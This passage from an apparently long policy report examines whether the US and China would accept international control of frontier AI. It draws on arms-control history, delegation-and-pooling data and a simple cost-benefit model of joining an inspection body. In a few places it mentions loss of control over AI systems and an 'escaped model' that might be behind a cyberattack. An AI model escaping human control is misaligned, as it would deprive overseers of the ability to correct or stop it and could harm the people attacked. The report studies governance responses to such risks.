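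Two governments can also act quickly when they want little from each other. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May and held the first session by September. Agreements that set real limits take longer. New START took about a year to negotiate, and the INF Treaty took six years, including a long break after the Soviet delegation walked out.

A bilateral treaty also gives both countries equal rights. This is especially attractive to China, because American allies could not outvote it, as they could have outvoted the Soviet Union under Baruch's plan. But equal rights do not make it easy to agree on limits. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept a cap on nuclear warheads because it has just over 600, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China also has far fewer AI chips than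 the United States. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling low enough to have an effect would require the United States to give up more.

Other countries would have no vote, even on matters that affect them directly. The INF Treaty had only two parties, but many of the American missiles were in Western Europe, so five allies had to sign a separate agreement to let Soviet inspectors onto their territory. A US–China deal on AI could impose duties on allied data centres without giving allied governments a say in its terms. It also would not have to help poorer countries. If the two powers agreed to keep models that can hack away from everyone except approved users, the Kenyan hospitals would need permission under a rule that Kenya did not help write.

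The two governments also do not build most of the models, whereas Cold War governments owned the missiles they were counting. OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors decide how to train their models and often discover problems first, so each government would have to require its own companies to do what it had promised the other government.

### Why open weights weaken American control

The United States cannot control who uses a Chinese model once its weights are public. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and no company sees their requests.

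An American restriction on hosted access therefore withholds only the capabilities that the best open models still lack. Those models were well behind in the simulated network attack, but according to Anthropic they could already produce the attack code that led to the June shutdown.

The restriction also works only for a limited time. If open models took eight months to match a new American one, Washington would have eight months to get software repaired before attackers everywhere had similar tools. The delay helps only organisations that can use it. If the Kenyan hospitals cannot get the American model, criminals may attack them with an open model while they wait for permission to defend themselves with a better one.

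The US government can try to restrict access to hardware instead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. This may slow the training of the next Chinese model and make it harder to serve many users. It has much less effect on a criminal group, which needs only enough chips to run a model that is already public. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Their lead helps defenders who can use the American models, but attackers can still use the open ones.

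China's government could close much of this gap by stopping its developers from publishing their most capable models. A bilateral agreement might bar companies in both countries from releasing the weights of models above a set level of hacking ability. Breaches would be unusually easy to detect because anyone could see the released weights, although the two sides would first have to agree on a test. Finding something to offer China in return would be harder. Open models win users for Chinese companies abroad, and access to American chips may be a weaker incentive than it once was. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy. Developers in other countries could also keep publishing their models.

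### A first step or a substitute?

The history of chemical weapons is the best argument that a bilateral deal can lead to an international body. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and try out inspections. A year later they signed an agreement to stop production and destroy most of their weapons. That agreement never took effect, but the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, with its own inspectors. By then, the two countries with the largest stockpiles had shown others that they were willing to disarm.

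Nuclear history supports both views. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the IAEA far more to inspect. But they never let the IAEA inspect their own arsenals, which they continued to handle between themselves.

Frontier AI looks more like the nuclear case, because neither government wants to give up its best models. The incident channel could still help an international body later. If the two countries agreed on what counts as a serious incident, others could adopt the definition, and a body such as the UN's scientific panel could collect the reports. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, though she expected limited results.

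But a working channel would also give the two governments one less reason to accept anything stronger. They could warn each other of the most frightening accidents without admitting inspectors or consulting anyone else. Trump has shown no wish to involve outsiders. Before the three-way meeting in Shenzhen, he said the leaders would discuss protecting their countries' sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations", and named the International Criminal Court. China has proposed its own AI organisation but has not offered to let it inspect Chinese developers.

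The United States and China are therefore more likely to agree privately on how to treat their own models, perhaps with common rules for everyone else. An international body might then check whether other countries followed those rules, much as the IAEA does, while the two countries continued to decide who could use their models.

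## When states delegate, and whether AI meets the conditions

In the nine cases, governments were more willing to let outsiders check on them than decide for them, and powerful countries often secured exemptions.

| Case | Power ceded | Power kept | Who was exempt | What induced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None | Everything | Nobody, though America would have kept its bombs until the last stage | Nothing sufficed |
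| IAEA | Inspection of civilian nuclear material | Fuel, weapons and binding sanctions | The five recognised weapon states, almost entirely | Access to reactors, and assurance about neighbours |
| Euratom | Inspection of companies, and legal control of fuel contracts | In practice, the choice of supplier | Military material, chiefly French | Fear of a fuel shortage, and a parallel deal on trade |
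| Export control clubs | In CoCom, a veto over one another's sales; later, only joint lists and conditions | Export licences | Members, from rules aimed at outsiders | A common enemy, American aid and American re-export rules |
| OPCW | Routine inspection of industry, and the power to assign blame | Export controls, and an American right to refuse inspections | Nobody under the treaty | Weapons of little use, and trade limits on non-members |
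| American models, 2026 | None | All decisions on foreign access | Approved American organisations | No agreement; allies could only ask |
| EU AI Office | Power to test, fine and remove models | National security, chips and data centres | Purely military systems | A single market, and few developers to protect |
| United Nations | Advice and a place to meet | Every decision | Nobody, since nothing binds | Very low cost |
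| United States and China | A promise to talk and to report incidents | Everything else | Not applicable | Fear of accidents |

CoCom is the only case in the table in which a government gave others a say over who could have a technology in which it led the world. The United States could accept CoCom's veto because it usually wanted stricter rules than its allies did.

### Why governments tie their own hands

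A government that keeps complete freedom of action struggles to make believable promises, because others know it can change its mind. An international body can help. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) stresses two useful properties of such bodies. They are centralised, with a permanent organisation and its own staff, and independent, with the authority to act with some autonomy, and often neutrality, within a defined area. The United States wanted both properties when it handed its nuclear inspections abroad to the IAEA, because other countries had doubted American inspectors.

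By the same reasoning, the United States has a commercial motive to bind itself on AI. In June it showed foreign customers that it could cut them off overnight. A bank in Nairobi would find a US promise of reliable access more convincing if an outside body could rule on it. But binding itself would also carry a sovereignty cost, which Abbott and Snidal, in their later article on hard and soft law, expect to be especially high in matters of national security. So far the security argument has prevailed in Washington.

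Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue that governments adjust five features of an institution to suit the problem they are trying to solve: who belongs, what it covers, how far it centralises tasks, who controls it, and how easily members can change or escape the terms. They conjecture that uncertainty leads governments to want more flexibility. An early AI treaty would therefore probably have a short term, regular reviews and an easy exit. Those clauses would make governments more willing to sign the treaty but less confident in relying on it.

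They also expected that more members would mean more centralisation and less control for each member. Hooghe and Marks point out that the project's own case studies gave this little support, but in their own data on 72 organisations, larger organisations tend to have both more delegation and more pooling. Members of an organisation that covers many subjects delegate more to its staff, who can manage the complexity, but keep their vetoes because they cannot foresee which votes will cause trouble at home.

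Governments would want a veto in a body responsible for AI in general, because AI affects medicine, banking, schools and war. They might accept majority votes in a body that dealt only with, say, models able to break into computer networks. The evidence for this is a correlation across very different organisations, so it can't settle the question, but the IAEA and the OPCW both have narrow tasks and take important decisions by vote.

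### Inspecting a rival without learning too much

Arms control ought to be common, since two rivals who both spend less on weapons can keep the same balance and save money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it is rare because inspectors see more than whether a government is complying. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a government can nearly always prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors.

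Their argument compares two levels of openness. The inspecting side needs at least enough to make cheating too risky. The inspected side can safely allow only so much before its rival learns things that would help it attack or build better weapons. A deal is possible if

openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness that is safe to allow

The left-hand side rises when a country could arm quickly, when cheating would bring a large advantage, or when the weapon resembles something civilian. The right-hand side falls when other secrets are close to what inspectors must see. In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

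Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty described as the "bareness of the cupboard".

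Iraq is the clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit. But Saddam had reason to keep them out, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this misreading contributed to the 2003 war.

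Better inspection methods can sometimes verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead used a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An AI treaty would need a comparable way to show that a data centre was not training a forbidden model, without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

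Coe and Vaynman suggest that deals should be easier with a neutral inspector who reports only whether a country complies, better monitoring from outside a country, and more open societies. The idea of a neutral inspector is the best theoretical argument for an international AI body. But it works only if both sides trust the inspector to report violations and to keep everything else from the rival's spies, and Iraq's experience with inspections gives governments a reason to doubt that.

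The theory fits its cases well. The arms races in those cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that doesn't mean fear of exposure explains all of it, since Stalin wanted a bomb regardless of what inspectors might see.

### How much authority international bodies have

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 international organisations on delegation and pooling for each year from 1950 to 2010. Both scales run from 0, where governments keep full control, to 1. They cover six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the founding rules, setting the budget, dealing with members who don't pay, and making policy.

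The pooling score starts with the voting rule: 0 if each state decides alone, 0.33 for unanimity, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. The score falls if the decision isn't fully binding or if national parliaments must ratify it. For example, if members of an AI council could set binding safety rules by a two-thirds vote, the final vote would score 0.66. If the rules were only advice, the score would fall to about 0.17 (0.66 × 0.25). Even a simple majority vote would score only 0.25 if the resolutions were non-binding.

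Among the 51 organisations that existed from 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 over the period, and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. The scores and rankings of some relevant bodies vary widely.

| Body | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The most delegation of 72 bodies in 2010 | Hooghe and Marks |
| NATO | 0.28 for delegation and 0 for pooling in 2010, on an earlier version of the scales | Hooghe and Marks |
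| International Civil Aviation Organization | Median pooling above 0.60, with no national veto in any of the six areas | Hooghe and colleagues |
| IAEA | Among the most extensive pooling; two-thirds votes of its Board and its General Conference can suspend a member | Hooghe and colleagues |
| High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community | One of only two secretariats found to make final decisions, from 1952 to 1967 | Hooghe and colleagues |

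NATO, which scores zero, commits its members to defend one another but does not let a majority outvote any of them. The IAEA ranks high, but the measure records only formal rules. The Agency's members could vote to suspend Iran, but they can't get an inspector into a bombed enrichment plant. The 76 bodies in Hooghe, Marks and colleagues' *International authority* dataset do not include the OPCW.

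Governments are least willing to delegate final decisions. Staff and other independent bodies often help to set the agenda, where average delegation is 0.24, but for final decisions the average is 0.05 and the median is zero. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) used a different method to study 34 organisations and also found that states mostly remain in control of policy. It found monitoring and enforcement comparatively weak as well, which suggests that the IAEA and the OPCW are unusual. Governments probably accepted strong inspection from these two bodies because a single hidden violation could kill thousands of people. Advocates of AI inspections would have to persuade governments that AI is dangerous in the same way.

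A weak AI body might gain strength later, though this is more likely to happen through delegation than through pooling. Delegation changed in 49 of the 76 organisations and increased in 44 of those, but Hooghe and colleagues found that the organisations with the most pooling mostly began that way. The UN's AI panel could plausibly acquire more staff and duties over the years. It is less likely that governments that insisted on unanimity at the start would later let a majority overrule them.

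### A worked example

A simple model shows why one country may refuse an arrangement that another welcomes. A state joins if

(p − q) × L > D + S

Here p is the chance of a disaster without the international body, q the chance with it, and L the loss if the disaster happens. D is the value of the discretion the state would give up, and S is the harm from exposing its secrets. All the numbers below are invented.

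Suppose L is 1,000 and the body would cut the risk from 5 to 2 per cent. Each state then gains 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. A country that leads in AI has a lot of discretion and many secrets to lose, so its D + S is 50. A country without frontier developers has a D + S of 5.

| Situation | Gain | D + S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, risk falls from 5% to 2% | 30 | 5 | Joins |
| Leader, risk falls from 5% to 2% | 30 | 50 | Refuses |
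| Leader, risk falls from 9% to 2% | 70 | 50 | Joins |
| Leader, risk falls from 5% to 2%, follower pays it 22 | 52 | 50 | Joins |

The leader joins if it comes to believe that the risk without the body is above 7 per cent, or if the follower pays it enough. The leader needs more than 20 to gain from joining, and the follower gains as long as it pays less than 25. At a payment of 22, the leader gains 2 and the follower gains 3.

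Coe and Vaynman's problem fits the same formula, because stricter inspection lowers q but raises S. Suppose the leader's 50 consists of 20 for discretion and 30 for exposure. Lighter inspection might cut exposure to 5 but leave the risk at 4 per cent, for a gain of 10 and a cost of 25. Stricter inspection might cut the risk to 1 per cent but raise exposure to 60, for a gain of 40 and a cost of 80. The leader refuses both of these, as well as the original inspection, because the cost exceeds the gain in each case. If a new technique cut the exposure from the original inspection to 5, the gain would still be 30 but the cost would fall to 25, and the leader would join without any payment.

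The model leaves out a great deal. It treats each country as a single actor that knows p, but governments' estimates of p differ by large factors. It assumes that the body works only if the leader joins, so no country can stay outside and benefit from safety that others provide. If there were two leaders and each needed more than 20, a single follower could not compensate both, and several followers would each hope that the others would do so. The model also omits timing, although the order of concessions helped to defeat the 1946 plan. It does not include the danger that a powerful international body might abuse its position.

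### What leaders, allies and other countries want

The two leading countries have different reasons to refuse. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wishes. The paper also argues that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential weights and training methods. Both countries hope that winning the race will bring an advantage the other can't match, which raises D well above the value of today's sales.

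American allies fall between leader and follower. They would gain from guaranteed access to American models, but they depend on the United States for chips and often for defence, so they have reason not to press too hard for it. Several have advantages of their own to protect. The Netherlands licenses the export of ASML's machines, France has Mistral, and Britain's testers have better access to American models than they might get through an international inspectorate. An ally with a privileged arrangement may prefer keeping it to sharing a weaker right with everyone.

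Most other countries are more concerned with access to AI than with the possible disaster in the formula. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many developing countries put access to computing power and training data ahead of writing their own rules. A body that inspected data centres would cost Kenya almost nothing, so the Kenyan government might well join. But it would have much more reason to spend money and diplomatic effort on a body that could get its hospitals access to a model. In the worked example, the followers' offer to the leaders therefore depends on what the body does for the followers, and guaranteeing them access would raise the leaders' D.

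### How AI measures up

**Verifiability.** Large data centres, like battleships, are not easy to hide, because they take years to plan and use so much electricity. Two rivals could probably monitor each other's largest sites from outside and agree to limit their size. But that limit would quickly become less effective, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given model needs. Limits on what the computers do would be harder to check, because the weights of a finished model fit on a few disks and inspectors would need to enter sites that hold the secrets rivals most want.

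Governments could make checking easier by also banning civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, leaving no civilian lorries to confuse with military ones, but the cost to the economy ruled that out. AI is much closer to lorries than to uranium in 1946, which had few civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to curb military competition without losing valuable civilian uses.

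**Concentration of supply.** Few countries make the essential chips and chipmaking machines, so a handful of governments could set conditions for everyone else, as nuclear suppliers did. This makes rules for buyers more likely, but rules for the leading suppliers less likely, because concentration also makes their freedom to decide whom they supply more valuable. Open models weaken both effects, because a country that can download a good model needs less from the suppliers.

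**Private ownership.** Wilkinson and colleagues consider private ownership an obstacle, because companies resist costly rules and know far more than the officials who regulate them. Events since they wrote in March 2026 have weakened part of this argument. The American order in June showed that a government can make a developer comply within hours, and since August the EU has had the legal power to compel disclosure. Private ownership might even help inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, civilian sites are safer to open to inspection than military ones because they hold fewer state secrets. That advantage shrinks as governments start to treat the models as strategic assets.

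If a country can train a dangerous model in a few months, inspectors have little time to notice, so they would need closer access than if the work took years. Treaties take longer than that to negotiate, and one that named particular models or abilities would be out of date before it took effect, so it would have to let some body update the rules. Fast progress therefore makes delegation more useful, but it also makes governments more reluctant to sign, because they can't tell what the body will be regulating in three years.

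**Military value.** Chemical weapons are a discouraging precedent because the United States had already decided to destroy its stockpile when it accepted a ban. AI models that find flaws in software are already useful to spies and soldiers, and both leading countries expect later models to be more useful. They would give up much less under a narrow ban on uses that neither military wants, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons.

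**Shared fear.** American and Chinese officials both worry about losing control of AI, and this worry led to their incident channel. But fear raises the gain from joining only if governments believe the body would reduce the danger. If the leader in the worked example estimated the risk at 9 per cent without the body and 8 per cent with it, the gain would be only 10 and it would still refuse. Each country also fears that the other will get ahead, which makes both less willing to accept inspection.

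**Inducements.** In most of the successful cases, strong states induced weaker ones to accept controls by offering reactors, aid or access to trade. With AI, the countries that are behind would have to induce the leaders. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits, under which American companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. The EU and other large markets could similarly admit only models from countries that accept inspection. The United States gave up foreign sales of two models for 18 days in June, but that doesn't show that it would accept a permanent loss. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the countries that made it, because their own hospitals and banks use those models.

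Some powers meet these conditions much better than others. Common test methods and incident reports expose few secrets and leave states' discretion almost intact. Counting chips or checking large data centres would require the leading states to give up more secrecy and discretion, but might become acceptable with better techniques. A body that decided who could use frontier models would take away most of the discretion these states value, however much inspection improved.

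### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think the deadlock may break only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore, such as after a financial collapse set off by AI, a misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over a system. A visible shock can weaken opposition, speed up decisions and make coordination look necessary. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. They also treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis may produce bad governance or very little of it.

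The precedents mostly produced reporting duties and common standards. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to notify one another of accidents with cross-border effects, but each still decided whether to run its own reactors. National regulators still apply the common rules for banks. The nine cases follow a similar pattern. India's 1974 test led suppliers to impose conditions on buyers, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to better inspection of countries without nuclear weapons. In both cases, the new rules mainly constrained states other than those that pushed for them. Even the greatest shock, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, did not persuade either superpower to accept the 1946 plan.

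A crisis may also push governments towards national control. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, the United States tightened its control over access and left its allies waiting. After a serious AI attack, the victim might not know at first whether a criminal, a rival government or an escaped model was responsible. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn that countries increasingly disagree about basic facts. A government that suspected its rival would be unlikely to open its own data centres to inspectors so soon after the attack.

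Waiting for a crisis is also risky. If the figures in the worked example are annual, a disaster that caused a loss of 300 would equal ten years of the gain that the leader turned down. Some disasters, particularly those involving loss of control, might also leave nobody able to learn from them. The Chatham House paper says that crises are not desirable and doesn't recommend waiting for one. It advises preparing now, with draft treaties, agreed red lines, ways to shut models down, and safety institutes that have a formal role in an emergency. According to the paper, crises tend to activate arrangements that already exist, so what governments set up beforehand largely determines what they can do afterwards.

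Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) prefer to strengthen the weak set of institutions that already deals with AI, and to coordinate them better, without counting on a shock. The two approaches overlap in practice. For example, an agreed definition of a serious incident would be essential during a crisis but useful before one too. Gradual improvement is also safer because it brings benefits even if no crisis comes, though nothing in the nine cases suggests that it would persuade the leaders to give up decisions on access.

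Political change at home may offer a less destructive opening. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Some governments then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intrusive inspection, even though they had expected the other side to cheat. The INF negotiations succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet leadership decided that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspection. The next American president takes office in January 2029 and could be more or less willing than Trump to accept inspectors.
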